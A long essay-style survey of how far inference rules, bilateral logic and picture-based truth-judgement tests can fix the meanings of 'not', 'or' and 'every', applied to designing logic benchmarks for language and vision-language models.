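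Hartry Field objected to a similar argument by McGee about arithmetic. The argument was supposed to explain how words get determinate meanings, but it seemed to presuppose that future speakers could give a new word exactly the right meaning. Field replied that "future magic is no less mysterious than present magic". Murzi and Topey answer that the extended language only has to exist as an abstract pairing of symbols with objects, and no one has to be able to speak it. They add that people apply the rule because of a sentence's form, so they are disposed to apply it even to names that no one will ever introduce. They compare this disposition to that of a bathroom mirror, which is disposed to shatter if struck on Mars, even if it will never get there.

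The argument therefore depends on how far a disposition extends beyond the cases in which it shows itself. A tester can check a language model on only some cases. A model that applies the rule correctly to a thousand invented names might still fail on unusually formed names or in very long texts.

### The dispute over the introduction rule

Brîncuş accepts the step that gives the photographer a name. He objects to an earlier step, in which Murzi and Topey argue that "everything" must at least mean "every A" for some A. They reason that if every object the variable x can stand for is F, then "x is F" is true whichever of these objects x stands for, so "everything is F" is true by the rule for introducing "everything".

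In a proof, however, a reasoner can use that rule only after deriving "x is F" for an arbitrary x from finitely many premises. Brîncuş points out that in some systems mathematicians can prove that a property holds of 0, of 1, and so on for each number, but can't prove that it holds of an arbitrary number. Because Murzi and Topey's step also covers these cases, Brîncuş concludes that they tacitly use either a rule with infinitely many premises or an assumption about which objects the predicate applies to. He makes a similar objection to Jared Warren, whose argument introduces a new predicate and stipulates that it applies to the whole domain.

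Brîncuş had also used Carnap's interpretation against Murzi and Topey, taking "b is G" to be true. Murzi and Topey (2024), in *What Is Carnap’s Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, respond by distinguishing three types of argument in the style of Carnap:

- A Type I argument fixes an assignment of truth values and shows that it obeys the rules but fits no standard interpretation. The valuation that makes every sentence true is an example.
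- A Type II argument fixes a deviant truth condition for a logical word and shows that the rules remain valid under every assignment that fits it.
- A Type III argument fixes both the truth condition and some of the assignments.

Murzi and Topey accept Types I and II as legitimate, although whether such an argument succeeds depends on how the rules are formulated and validity is defined. They reject Type III because it can exclude the assignments that would cause problems. They argue that Brîncuş, by taking "b is G" to be true, leaves out the assignments on which b is not G. On some of these, everything is F, so the introduction rule requires "everything is F" to be true, while Carnap's truth condition makes it false.

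They find the same mistake in an example by del Valle-Inclán, in which each predicate applies either to everything or to nothing and "every" supposedly means "some". "Everything is F" and "something is F" then always have the same truth value, so the assignment of truth values is standard.

This reply deals with Carnap's example, but the worry about infinitely many cases is harder to answer. Murzi and Topey define a valid rule partly by what holds for every value of a variable, so their definition already quantifies over the objects in the domain. Brîncuş wants the rules to fix the meaning of "every" without such a definition, and he recommends adding an explicit rule with infinitely many premises.

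### Rules with infinitely many premises

The rule he has in mind is the ω-rule (omega rule), which lets a reasoner conclude "everything is F" from the premises "a is F", "b is F", "c is F" and so on, with one premise for each name. This excludes Garson's valuation, which makes all of these premises true and the conclusion false.

Baldwin and Brîncuş strengthen the rule so that F may mention objects outside the original list of names. Suppose the domain contains such an object, d. Each object on the list is distinct from d, so by the rule everything is distinct from d, including d itself, which is a contradiction. The domain therefore contains only the listed objects, and "every named thing" and "everything" cover the same objects. Murzi and Topey's argument instead extends "every" to the whole domain.

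The strengthened rule is enough to fix the structure of the natural numbers, but it needs a supply of names. Baldwin and Brîncuş note that the rule has no effect in a theory that has no names and whose axioms require only that there be infinitely many things. Critics might also object that the rule is circular, because it has a premise for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and so seems to presuppose the numbers whose structure it is supposed to fix. In a companion paper, *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics*, Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026) reply that the rule presupposes only the notions of a finite and a countably infinite collection, not arithmetic.

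A tester can't use the ω-rule directly, because no test item has infinitely many premises. An item could sum them up as "each numbered guest signed", but "each" is another word for "every", and its meaning is just as uncertain.

### What a tester can do

A tester can still borrow the idea of naming the objects left out, for example by introducing an invented name after the general premise: "Everyone in the room signed. A photographer was in the room. Call him Dan. Did Dan sign?" The correct answer is yes, but a model whose "everyone" covers only the people named before the premise would have no basis for answering yes.

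A model could also pass this item because the range of "everyone" grows. If the model reads "everyone" as "every named thing", the word covers Dan as soon as he has a name, and all the ordinary inferences about him are then valid. The tester can detect this by asking the same question twice without changing the facts. Suppose the photographer is the only person in the room who did not sign. The tester asks whether everyone signed, then mentions that the photographer is called Dan and asks again. The answer should be no both times. If it changes from yes to no, the name has changed the range.

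The tester can also ask about people the text doesn't mention individually. "There are at least five people in the room" contains no names, but it is false on the three non-standard readings in the table, because each counts fewer than five people. If the room contains exactly five people and the model treats this sentence as true, its "someone" and "everyone" cover all five. This check and the repeated question about signing depend on whether a sentence is true given certain facts, so they go beyond an inference test and share the difficulties of truth-judgement tests.

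Neither names nor numbers help with every domain. If the domain is infinite, A can leave out one unnamed object and still be infinite, so "there are at least n things" is true for every n. The tester can add only finitely many names, and the theorem applies again to the enlarged language. A may still leave out any object that has no name and is not the value of a function applied to named objects.

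### Ordinary limits on "everyone"

A host who says "everyone signed" and means only the guests is using "everyone" in its standard sense, over a smaller domain. A tester could mistake this for a deviant reading because, as the proof above shows, reading "every" as "every A" over a large domain gives each sentence the same truth value as the standard "every" over the smaller domain A. The relevant question is whether the photographer belongs to the domain under discussion.

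If someone asks about "everyone in the room, staff included", the host will count the photographer too. A speaker who gave "everyone" a non-standard meaning would still leave him out, even after agreeing that he belongs to the group being discussed.

Names also work differently in first-order logic than in conversation. In first-order logic, every name refers to something in the domain, so "everyone signed" entails "Napoleon signed" if the language contains the name "Napoleon". Nobody who heard "everyone signed" at a party would draw that conclusion. So unless the test item states the domain, a model that doesn't conclude that Dan signed may have assumed that "everyone" didn't include him.

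### "Everything" and "every guest"

Bonnay and Westerståhl prove their theorem for "everything", which combines with one predicate, while the "every" in "every guest signed" combines with two. The theorem also applies to this sentence on the textbook translation, "for every x, if x was a guest, then x signed", and the sentence then means that every guest in A signed. Oddly, "every photographer signed" and "no photographer signed" are then both true on the top-row reading, because nobody in A is a photographer.

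One could instead treat the two-place "every" as basic, standing for a relation between two sets. The result still holds if the language can form complex predicates. "Everything is F" can then abbreviate "every self-identical thing is F", which obeys the usual laws, so the theorem gives a set A. "Every guest signed" is equivalent to "every self-identical thing either signed or was not a guest", which is true exactly when all the guests in A signed.

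The fewer kinds of sentence a benchmark uses, the more readings of "every" fit its correct answers. If a benchmark uses only sentences of the form "every F is G", with simple predicates and no names, its valid arguments are the trivial "every F is F" and chains, such as the one from "every rath is a tove" and "every tove is a borogove" to "every rath is a borogove". These arguments all remain valid if "every F is G" is read as "there are at least as many Gs as Fs". The invalid arguments also remain invalid. If an argument concludes "every F is G" but no chain of premises connects F to G, it has a counterexample with a single object. F applies to that object, as does every predicate that a chain of premises connects to F, but no other predicate does. The premises are then true, but the conclusion is false because there is one F and no G. No item in the benchmark could therefore distinguish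 this reading of "every" from the standard one.

The difference matters in arguments that contain a name. If Ana is the only guest and Ben the only signer, there are as many signers as guests, so "every guest signed" is true on the numerical reading. "Ana was a guest" is also true, but "Ana signed" is false, so it doesn't follow from the other two. The *LogicSkills* argument about Zindle the rath has the same form. If a model accepts that argument and its inferences preserve truth, it cannot be using the numerical "every".

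## Do richer questions rule out the wrong meanings of "not"?

An ordinary inference question has a single conclusion. Logicians have enriched such questions by allowing several conclusions at once, by adding rules for denying sentences, and by adding rules that take whole arguments as input. To fix the meaning of "not", an enrichment must rule out the valuation that makes every sentence true and any valuation that makes both a sentence and its negation false, such as the combined valuation for Ana and Ben.

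### Arguments with several conclusions

A multiple-conclusion argument can have any number of conclusions, including none. It is valid if every standard valuation that makes all the premises true also makes at least one conclusion true. A valuation is consistent with the enlarged list of valid arguments if it meets the same condition for each argument on the list.

Two of these arguments fix "not":

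- from A and "not A" to no conclusion at all
- from no premises to the two conclusions A and "not A"

The argument with no conclusion is valid because no standard valuation makes A and "not A" both true. The all-true valuation makes both true, so it is ruled out, because it would also have to make at least one conclusion true and there is none. Because the argument with no premises is valid, every consistent valuation must make A or "not A" true. The combined valuation makes neither "Ana signed" nor "Ana did not sign" true, so it is ruled out too.

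So exactly one of A and "not A" is true on every remaining valuation. This fact and the ordinary valid arguments, which are still on the list, together give the other connectives their standard meanings too.

Carnap used arguments of this kind in his own remedy, and Church objected in his 1944 review that this was "a concealed use of semantics". If a reader takes drawing the two conclusions A and "not A" at once to mean concluding "A or not A", as most will, the new argument adds nothing, because that sentence already follows from no premises in the ordinary consequence relation and the combined valuation makes it true. The argument rules out that valuation only for a reader who already knows that one of the two listed sentences must itself be true. That knowledge amounts to the fourth row of the truth table for "or", which the rules were supposed to supply.

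Asking the question in English runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the item is "Here are two sentences: 'Ana signed' and 'Ana did not sign'. Is at least one of them true?" The answer "yes" does not rule out a reading on which both are false if the model treats "'Ana signed' is true" as a longer way of writing "Ana signed". The question is then only whether Ana signed or did not sign, and a model with a non-standard "or" would also answer yes. "No" would be more informative, because a speaker with the standard "not" and "or" would not give that answer.

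Greg Restall's *Multiple Conclusions* (2005) explains multiple-conclusion arguments in terms of assertion and denial, without relying on "or". He argues that denying a sentence is different from asserting its negation. On this reading, if an argument is valid, nobody can coherently assert all its premises and deny all its conclusions. The validity of the argument from no premises to A and "not A" then means that nobody can coherently deny both. This answers Church, provided people can understand denial without already understanding "not".

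Inferentialists have another reason to hesitate, because they want to derive the meanings of logical words from how people actually reason. *Why conclusions should remain single* (Steinberger, 2011) argues that they should reject multiple-conclusion systems because these do not represent ordinary inference naturally. Defenders point to proof by cases, where a reasoner pursues two possibilities side by side. Shoesmith and Smiley gave one such example in their book on multiple-conclusion logic, but its several conclusions are all the same sentence. In *Rumfitt on Multiple Conclusions, Part 2* (2009), Restall concedes that this single case is not very satisfying, but replies that Shoesmith and Smiley's system also agrees with traditional proofs whenever there is only one conclusion, which he thinks should count in its favour.

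Steinberger's objection matters less to a tester, who can ask a model unnatural questions. But a wrong answer to such a question may show only that the model misunderstood the format.

### Denying as well as asserting

In 1996, Timothy Smiley proposed rules of inference that govern denials as well as assertions, and Ian Rumfitt developed the idea in 2000. Logicians call such rules bilateral. Incurvati and Smith (2009), in *Rejection and valuations*, illustrate the two acts with a question followed by "yes" or "no", as in "It is warm? No!" The rules for "not" and "or" include these:

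- from denying A, infer the assertion of "not A"
- from asserting "not A", infer the denial of A
- from denying A and denying B, infer the denial of "A or B"

An assertion is correct if the asserted sentence is true, and a denial is correct if the denied sentence is false. A valid bilateral inference never leads from correct premises to an incorrect conclusion.

On the all-true valuation, asserting "Ana did not sign" is correct but denying "Ana signed" is incorrect, so the second rule fails. On the combined valuation, "Ana signed" and "Ana did not sign" are both false. Denying "Ana signed" is therefore correct, but asserting "Ana did not sign" is incorrect, so the first rule fails. The rule for "or" also fails, because after correctly denying both sentences, it allows us to deny "Ana signed or Ana did not sign", even though that sentence is true.

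Smiley's system also has a rule that coordinates assertion and denial. If an assumption leads a reasoner both to assert and to deny the same sentence, the reasoner must reverse the assumption, replacing an assertion with a denial or a denial with an assertion. This makes the logic classical. For example, suppose someone asserts "not not A", and therefore denies "not A". If they also denied A, they would have to assert "not A", which they have denied. So they must assert A.

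Del Valle-Inclán shows that bilateral inferences are, technically, multiple-conclusion arguments in another notation. The translation moves every denied premise to the conclusions. For example, the inference from denying A to asserting "not A" becomes an argument with no premises and two conclusions, A and "not A". Both notations therefore rule out the same valuations, but he points out that this does not decide whether denial is a separate act.

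Multiple-conclusion and bilateral rules do less to rule out wrong meanings of "every" than of "not". Del Valle-Inclán takes the whole numbers other than 0 as the domain, but reads "every" as if 0 were included. If x stands for −1 and y for 1, no number in the domain lies between them, so "every z fails to lie between x and y" should be true. On his reading it is false, because 0 counts. The standard multiple-conclusion and bilateral rules for "every" remain valid on this reading, because any counterexample that uses 0 can be shifted along the number line until it avoids 0.

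The bilateral form has the advantage that people do answer questions with "no". Incurvati and Smith (2012), in *Is 'no' a force-indicator?*, give an everyday argument that uses such answers. If the answer to "Is John tall?" is no, and the answer to "Is John bald?" is no, then the answer to "Is John tall or bald?" is also no.

This suggests a simple test in which the tester asks a model whether "Ana signed" is true and, separately, whether "Ana did not sign" is true, given the same facts. Answering no to both breaks the first rule, and answering yes to both breaks the second. Quoting the negative sentence is safer than asking "Did Ana not sign?", because in English a "no" to that question can mean that she did not.

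### Does the problem return for denial?

Bilateral rules fix the meaning of "not" only if denial works as intended. Murzi and Hjortland (2009), in *Inferentialism and the Categoricity Problem*, consider a case where every assertion and every denial is correct. No rule can then lead from something correct to something incorrect, so all the rules are valid. But A and "not A" can both be correctly asserted, so "not" is hardly a negation. They conclude that Carnap's problem recurs at the level of assertion and denial.

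The second kind of valuation also has a counterpart. Suppose that an assertion or denial is correct only if it is correct on both standard valuations for Ana and Ben. Then it is correct to assert "Ana signed or Ben signed", but it is not correct to assert or to deny "Ana signed". A valid bilateral inference preserves correctness on each standard valuation, so it also preserves correctness in this stricter sense.

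Incurvati and Smith reply that Murzi and Hjortland should have started from truth and falsity, which belong to what a sentence expresses, because the correctness of an assertion or denial depends on them. By definition, a valuation makes every sentence either true or false, but not both. Asserting a sentence and denying it therefore cannot both be correct. One of them must be correct, however, which rules out the stricter notion of correctness.

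Incurvati and Smith defend treating the meaning of denial as fixed while leaving the meaning of "not" open. They say the question was whether bilateral rules fix the meaning of "not" for speakers who already assert and deny. They describe asserting and denying without using "not". Roughly, asserting something expresses high confidence in it, denying it expresses low confidence, and nobody can have both attitudes to the same thing.

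The reply works for a community of people whose practice is already known, but a tester has to find out whether a language model has such a practice. The reply also does not rule out the speaker who thinks that a sentence is true only if something settles it. That speaker would not deny "Ana signed" just because nothing settles it, and so would reject Incurvati and Smith's account of when a denial is correct.

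### Reasoning by cases

The third way to enrich the questions is to include rules that derive new arguments from old ones. The most familiar is reasoning by cases. If "A or B" follows from some background assumptions, and C follows from those assumptions plus A and also from those assumptions plus B, then C follows from the background assumptions alone.

James Garson noticed that such rules can exclude valuations that a list of valid arguments leaves in place. Whether they do depends on what it means for a rule to be valid. Say that a valuation satisfies an argument if it makes some premise false or the conclusion true. Murzi and Topey state the two options:

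- A rule is locally valid if each valuation that satisfies all the input arguments also satisfies the output argument.
- A rule is globally valid for a set of valuations if, whenever every valuation in the set satisfies all the inputs, every valuation in the set satisfies the output.

The next table shows reasoning by cases, with "Ana signed" (p) and "Ana did not sign" (not p) as the cases and p as the conclusion. The first three rows are the inputs, and the last is the output.

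| Argument | Only Ana signed | Only Ben signed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| from nothing to "p or not p" | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| from p to p | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| from "not p" to p | satisfied | not satisfied | satisfied |
| from nothing to p | satisfied | not satisfied | not satisfied |

The combined valuation satisfies the third argument only because it makes "not p" false. It therefore satisfies all three of the rule's inputs but not its output, so the rule is not locally valid if this valuation is allowed.

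The same reasoning applies to any valuation that makes "A or B" true but A and B both false. Such a valuation satisfies the argument from B to A because B is false, so by the rule A must be true, which contradicts the assumption. On the local reading, reasoning by cases therefore enforces the fourth row of the table for "or". If at least one sentence is false, this is enough to make the other connectives standard.

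It does not exclude the all-true valuation, which satisfies every argument that has a conclusion. Garson rules that valuation out by assuming that some sentence is false and, in a passage that del Valle-Inclán quotes, admits to "some feelings of guilt" about doing so. Murzi and Topey avoid this assumption by treating the symbol for absurdity as a punctuation mark rather than a sentence. The mark shows that an argument has reached a dead end. The argument from A and "not A" then has, in effect, no conclusion, so the all-true valuation makes its premises true but does not satisfy it.

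The global reading allows the second kind of valuation again. If the set of valuations is the three columns of the table, the rule does not apply to these inputs, because the valuation on which only Ben signed does not satisfy the third input. No other inputs give a counterexample either. If all three valuations satisfy the inputs, the two standard ones also satisfy the output, and so does the combined valuation, because it satisfies every argument that both standard ones satisfy. Del Valle-Inclán proves more generally that if the valuation that makes only tautologies true is added to the set of all standard valuations, every globally valid rule remains globally valid, as long as its arguments have one conclusion each.

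Philosophers disagree about which reading to use. Garson abandoned the local reading because it can give a word a meaning that its rules do not fully capture. For example, on the local reading, the usual rules for "if" fix its classical truth table, but on their own they cannot prove Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, where the arrow means "if … then". Del Valle-Inclán sees no serious difficulty, because logicians can either add a rule that proves the law or accept that rules can fix a word's meaning without proving everything that follows from it. Murzi and Topey prefer the local reading because, for arguments without premises, it amounts to the familiar requirement that rules preserve truth.

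A tester cannot settle which reading applies by observing that a model accepts reasoning by cases. Before using the rule, a careful reasoner derives C from A and C from B. If these derivations are sound, every valuation under consideration satisfies both arguments, and the two readings agree. They disagree only when one valuation happens to satisfy an argument that another does not, as the combined valuation does with the step from "Ana did not sign" to "Ana signed". No competent reasoner takes that step, so nobody's reasoning shows how the rule should apply to it.

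Ordinary test items that ask a model to reason from a supposition therefore don't help rule out the wrong meanings. For example, a model is told that Ana or Ben signed the guest book. It supposes that Ana did and concludes that the book has a signature, then supposes that Ben did and concludes the same. It can now accept that conclusion without supposing either. The host who is unsure who signed can reason this way, and so can the speaker who thinks that nothing settles who signed.

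An item that mentions truth can do a little more. Suppose that Ana signed. Then the sentence "Ana signed" is true. Suppose instead that she did not. Then "Ana did not sign" is true. The tester asks whether it follows that one of these sentences is true. The host says yes. The other speaker can accept both steps but has to reject the conclusion, because for that speaker neither sentence is true until something settles the matter. A model that answered like the other speaker would therefore give some evidence of a non-standard reading. Accepting the conclusion shows less, since the model may treat "'Ana signed' is true" as just another way of saying "Ana signed".

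### What the label "Unknown" covers

Most inference benchmarks use none of these enrichments, but the common three-way format can seem to, because "True" resembles an assertion and "False" a denial. If the only premise is that exactly one of Ana and Ben signed, the correct labels are the same on two different views of the facts.

| Hypothesis | Correct label | If the answerer lacks information | If nothing settles who signed |
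|---|---|---|---|
| Ana signed | Unknown | true or false | not true |
| Ana did not sign | Unknown | true or false | not true |
| Ana signed or Ana did not sign | True | true | true |
| Ana and Ben both signed | False | false | false |

The third column describes ordinary uncertainty about a standard valuation, and the last column matches the combined valuation.

The label "False" does not separate the two views, because benchmarks define it through negation. Labelling "Ana and Ben both signed" "False" is therefore equivalent to labelling "Ana and Ben did not both sign" "True". Checking that a model does both usefully tests its consistency, but it replaces denying the first sentence with asserting the second.

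If the test removes "Unknown" and forces a yes or no, an uncertain model might answer no to both "Ana signed" and "Ana did not sign". This breaks a bilateral rule, but the model may be using "no" to mean "that does not follow". If it instead answers yes to one sentence and no to the other, its answers obey the rules even if it guessed.

A better format would split "Unknown" into two answers: "one of these two sentences is true, but the information does not show which" and "neither sentence is true". The host would choose the first, and the speaker who thinks that nothing settles who signed would choose the second. But a model might choose the host's answer because its training text often states that every sentence is true or false. Its choice would then be evidence of what it has learned to say about truth, and weaker evidence of how it uses "not".

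### Is a model's "no" a denial?

The logician Gottlob Frege thought that to deny a sentence is to assert its negation. Incurvati and Schlöder reconstruct his argument in *Weak Rejection*. Suppose a speaker reasons that if the accused was not in Berlin at the time of the murder, he did not commit it, and that he was not in Berlin, so he did not commit it. The "not" in the "if" clause cannot be a denial, since the speaker is not denying anything there. Frege argued that for the inference to work, the second premise must assert the same negative sentence that appears in the "if" clause.

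Mark Textor made a similar case about the word "no". A guide to identifying trees might ask "Is this tree deciduous? If no, you need to go to #4." A reader who answers no concludes that they need to go to #4. Textor argued that "no" must mean the same both times, so the reader's answer cannot be a denial. Incurvati and Smith reply that the reader's reasoning works even if the meanings differ. The reader denies that the tree is deciduous, infers the assertion that it is not, and applies the instruction. The step from the denial to the negative assertion is always available, so it is unsurprising that English uses "no" for both.

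Such examples therefore don't show which account fits a model's "no", but the difference affects what a yes/no test can establish. If "no" is short for "Ana did not sign", the test only adds another sentence to the language. The all-true valuation can make that sentence true along with "Ana signed", so the bilateral rules exclude no more wrong meanings of "not" than ordinary rules do.

Incurvati and Smith's account requires a denial to exclude the assertion of the same sentence. The probabilities of a language model's possible next tokens add up to one, so "yes" and "no" cannot both be highly probable. This does not show that the model meets the requirement, because the same limit applies to "yes" and "yeah", which do not contradict each other. Comparing the model's separate answers would give more relevant evidence. If it denies that Ana signed, it should not, given the same information,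 assert elsewhere that she did or rely on her signature in later reasoning.

A "no" can also be weaker than a denial. Asked "Did Ana or Ben sign?", a speaker might answer "No, Ana, Ben or Cleo did." This speaker refuses to accept that the signer was Ana or Ben but has not ruled it out. Incurvati and Schlöder call this weak rejection. "Not A" does not follow from a weak "no", so if a model's "no" is weak, its answers no longer exclude the combined valuation. A tester can check for this by asking whether Ana might still have signed.

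Suppositions are harder to handle. The rule that coordinates assertion and denial covers what a reasoner should do when an assumption leads to a clash, and the assumption may itself be a denial. Incurvati and Smith acknowledge that if the steps of an inference are actual judgements, it is unclear what a reasoner does when assuming a denial. In at least one place, Frege answered that people who reason from assumptions only pretend to infer. The prompt "Suppose the answer to 'Did Ana sign?' is no" raises the same difficulty, because "no" is part of a longer sentence and the model can follow the instruction without denying anything.

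## Do tests against a scene or known facts settle it?

In a truth-judgement test, the tester first fixes the facts, for example with a picture, and then checks the model's verdict against them instead of comparing one sentence with another.

Suppose a picture shows a guest book that only Cleo signed. A model that uses "not" and "or" in the standard way will call "Ana signed" wrong, "Ana did not sign" right and "Ana or Ben signed" wrong. Rejecting "Ana signed" rules out the valuation that makes every sentence true. Also accepting "Ana did not sign" rules out, for this picture, any valuation that makes both "Ana signed" and its negation false. Rejecting "Ana or Ben signed" matches the fourth row of the table for "or", where both parts are false, which valid arguments leave open. A weak "no", which expresses only a lack of evidence, is less of a problem here because the picture shows everything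 relevant.

Pictures also contain objects without names. The non-standard readings of "every" cover only some of the objects in the domain, and a tester can look for them using a picture of five dots, each a different colour. If one dot is blue, "Every dot has a colour other than blue" is false only because of that dot, so a model whose "every" left it out would accept the sentence. The tester can check all five dots without naming them by repeating the test for each colour, provided that "every" covers the same dots each time.

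The host who is unsure who signed and the speaker who thinks nothing settles it agree once they can read the signature, so a fully visible scene does not distinguish them. The tester has to hide a fact and reveal it later. For example, the tester can turn over a face-down card, show that it is red, and ask the model whether "The card is red" was already true before the card was turned over. If the model answers no, it seems to count a sentence as true only once someone has established it. A "yes" shows less, because the model may take the question to be whether the card was already red. For vague cases, such as a dot between red and orange, the tester has no known fact to compare the model's answer with.

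### Quine on assent and dissent

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed identifying logical words in much this way. He imagined a linguist with no dictionary or interpreter who can observe only which sentences speakers accept or reject in which circumstances. A word means "not" if adding it to a short sentence makes speakers reject what they would have accepted and accept what they would have rejected. A word means "and" if speakers accept a compound sentence formed with it exactly when they accept both parts, and "or" if they reject the compound exactly when they reject both parts. Quine specified short sentences because people lose track of long ones.

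Quine thought the method failed for "every", because the linguist has to know what speakers count as one object. Applied to dots, his point is that a translator could take "dot" to refer to all the ink that makes up the dots, and "every" to mean "lies wholly within". "Every dot is red" would then mean that the ink of the dots lies wholly within the red ink. As long as the dots don't overlap, this is true of the same pictures as the standard reading. Asking how many dots there are seems to provide evidence against this translation, but Quine thought the linguist could translate the counting words differently too.

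In *The Roots of Reference* (1974), Quine also found a gap in the method for "and" and "or". A speaker who is unsure whether an animal is a mouse and unsure whether it is a chipmunk will still reject "It is a mouse and it is a chipmunk". But a speaker who is unsure whether it is a mouse and unsure whether it is in the kitchen may also be unsure about "It is a mouse and it is in the kitchen". The same verdicts on the parts can therefore go with different verdicts on the compound. Quine concluded that people learn the two-valued truth tables later, as part of a theory.

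### A small battery

A tester of an English-speaking model can assume that "dot" means dot. With that assumption, the pictures below rule out most of the wrong readings discussed so far and some simpler mistakes.

| Picture | Sentence | Correct verdict | What the verdict excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| one red dot | The dot is not red. | wrong | ignoring "not"; making every sentence true |
| one blue dot | The dot is red. | wrong | making every sentence true |
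| the same blue dot | The dot is not red. | right | making a sentence and its negation both false |
| one grey square | The square is not white. | right | reading "not white" as "black" |
| a blue dot and a green square | The dot is red or the square is red. | wrong | an "or" that is true when both halves are false |
| ten red dots | Every dot is red. | right | always answering "wrong" |
| nine red dots and one blue dot | Every dot is red. | wrong | reading "every" as "most" or "some" |
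| five dots of different colours | Every dot has a colour other than blue (then the same for each other colour). | wrong each time | an "every" that leaves out any of the dots |
| two blue dots and three red squares | Every dot is red. | wrong | reading it as "there are at least as many red things as dots" |
| two red dots and a red square | Every dot is red. | right | requiring dots and red things to match one-to-one |

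The battery omits a picture with no dots, because English speakers disagree about whether "Every dot is red" is true of such a picture. It also includes few connectives. Suppose a model treated at least one sentence as false and followed the truth table for "or" with every pair of sentences. If its inferences were also correct, its other connectives would have their standard meanings. But the pictures can test only a few pairs.

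### How models judge pictures

Vision-language models accept both pictures and text. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested them on about 79,000 items built from photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, the model chooses among four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny, such as "This image includes A but not B". Most of the models were variants of CLIP, which converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers and matches a picture to the caption with the closest numbers. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly on 82 per cent of items where the right caption was affirmative, but on only 3 per cent where it was negative. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

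CLIP scored far below chance because it gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same numbers. A caption saying that no person is present therefore scores as a good match for a picture of a person. The paper's title suggests a broader failure than its results support, since Alhamoud and colleagues report in the appendix that LLaVA, which combines a picture encoder from CLIP with a language model, did much better. They suggest this is because image captions rarely mention what is absent, whereas a language model learns from text with plenty of negation.

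Models built like LLaVA still make mistakes. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 models on negated questions about pictures and found that accuracy first falls and then rises as models get larger. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026), Cai, Rostami and Thomason gave the same test to newer models. Three models with about eight billion parameters scored between 65.1 and 73.2 per cent; guessing between the two options would score 50. The scores rose to between 75.5 and 79.1 per cent when each model also received a one-sentence strategy it had written after seeing similar questions. The models had no further training, so some of their errors did not come from an inability to see what was in the picture.

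Cai and colleagues also tried a fixed rule: remove the negation, answer the positive question, then choose the other option. This lowered the score of the small model Qwen3VL-2B from 51.0 to 29.8 per cent, as would happen if it often answered the positive question and then failed to switch. Newer models have trouble too. Yoon and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer under negation in only 61 per cent of cases on one set of picture questions and 57 per cent on another.

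Ignoring "not" is a cruder failure than the one Carnap described, and even an inference test could detect it. A model that ignores the word gives a sentence and its negation the same verdict, so it accepts both whenever the sentence is true. Any conclusion follows from a sentence together with its negation, but the model also rejects some sentences, so its verdicts conflict with a valid argument.

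Padmanabhan and colleagues tested ten vision-language models on "all" and "some", using 840 questions about pictures and 900 about written scenes. Many models wrongly answered no to questions such as "Are all of them red?" when all the objects were that colour, often doing no better than chance. The same models did well when none of the objects had the colour. On written scenes where only some objects had it, all ten were nearly perfect. Models that tend to answer no would therefore have scored well on a written test with only false "all" sentences. Only the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL were almost perfect throughout.

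The non-standard readings of "every" leave some objects out, which makes "every dot is red" easier to satisfy. They can therefore produce a wrong "yes", but never a wrong "no" to a true "all" sentence. Several models did wrongly answer "yes" about pictures of mixed objects. They might have interpreted "all" in a way that left out the objects that didn't fit, but they might also have failed to detect those objects.

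*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) separates errors in reading a picture from errors in using a word, for quantity words other than "every". Participants see squares and circles and choose "most", "many", "some" or "a few" to describe the squares, then estimate what proportion of the objects are squares. For "every", a tester could show a picture in which one dot is not red and ask how many dots are not red. If a model answers "one" but still accepts "Every dot is red", the problem is its use of the word. If it answers "none", it has misread the picture.

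The same check matters for "most". *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of `Most'* (2019) describes two ways to verify that most of the dots are yellow. One is to compare the number of yellow dots with the number of others, and the other is to pair yellow dots with others and see whether any yellow ones remain. Both give the same truth condition. Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, designed pictures to find out which method a model had learned. The model seemed to estimate the numbers roughly, and its accuracy fell as their ratio approached one, as Weber's law predicts. So a model that gets "most" wrong with eleven yellow dots and ten blue ones may know the word but estimate badly.

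Testing models on tables avoids the problem of whether they can interpret an image. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), models generated statements about tables and wrote Python code to check them. For the three strongest models, human annotators agreed with the code's results 91.5 to 97.5 per cent of the time. Some of the code that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for "most" rejected a statement if a single row didn't fit, so it tested for "all". Code written for a logical word makes a truth condition explicit and can be run on new tables. It is weaker evidence of how the model uses the word in ordinary text, where the model may not follow the code it wrote.

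Models' results can also change with the format of the question. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) compared models with 20,300 human ratings of sentences containing words like "a few" and "many". The models' results were inconsistent across three test formats, and Wong and colleagues suggest that judging and producing such words rely on different processes.

A model's verdict may also depend on more than whether the sentence is true. "At least three dots are red" suggests that the speaker doesn't know the exact number, so it sounds odd beside a picture that plainly shows three. *Can Vision-Language Models Infer Speaker's Ignorance?* (2025) cites an experiment in which truth-value judgements detected this suggestion better than inference questions did. Likewise, a model may reject "Some dots are red" when all of them are red because the sentence is misleading. Padmanabhan and colleagues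 avoided this problem by asking about "some" only when some of the objects lacked the colour.

### From two cups to four

Psychologists who study infants and animals also have to separate logical reasoning from simpler strategies that give the same answers. In one task, an experimenter hides food under one of two cups and shows that one cup is empty. Choosing the other cup fits the inference "A or B, not A, therefore B". Great apes pass this test, as do children from 23 months. But a subject could also pass by treating each cup as a separate possibility and avoiding the empty one, without connecting the two.

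In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey arranged four cups in two pairs, A with B and C with D, and hid one sticker in each pair. If A turns out to be empty, B certainly has a sticker, while C and D each have an even chance of having one. A child who tracks four separate possibilities and crosses out A has no reason to prefer B, and will choose it a third of the time. According to a review of the results in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025), three-year-olds chose B well above chance, while younger children and chimpanzees chose it about half the time.

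Brian Leahy and Carey explain the rate of one half by supposing that these subjects guess one location in each pair and treat the guesses as facts. A subject who guessed A switches to B on seeing that A is empty. The subject then has one guess in each pair, B and either C or D, and picks between them at random. On this account, the subject never represents two alternatives at once.

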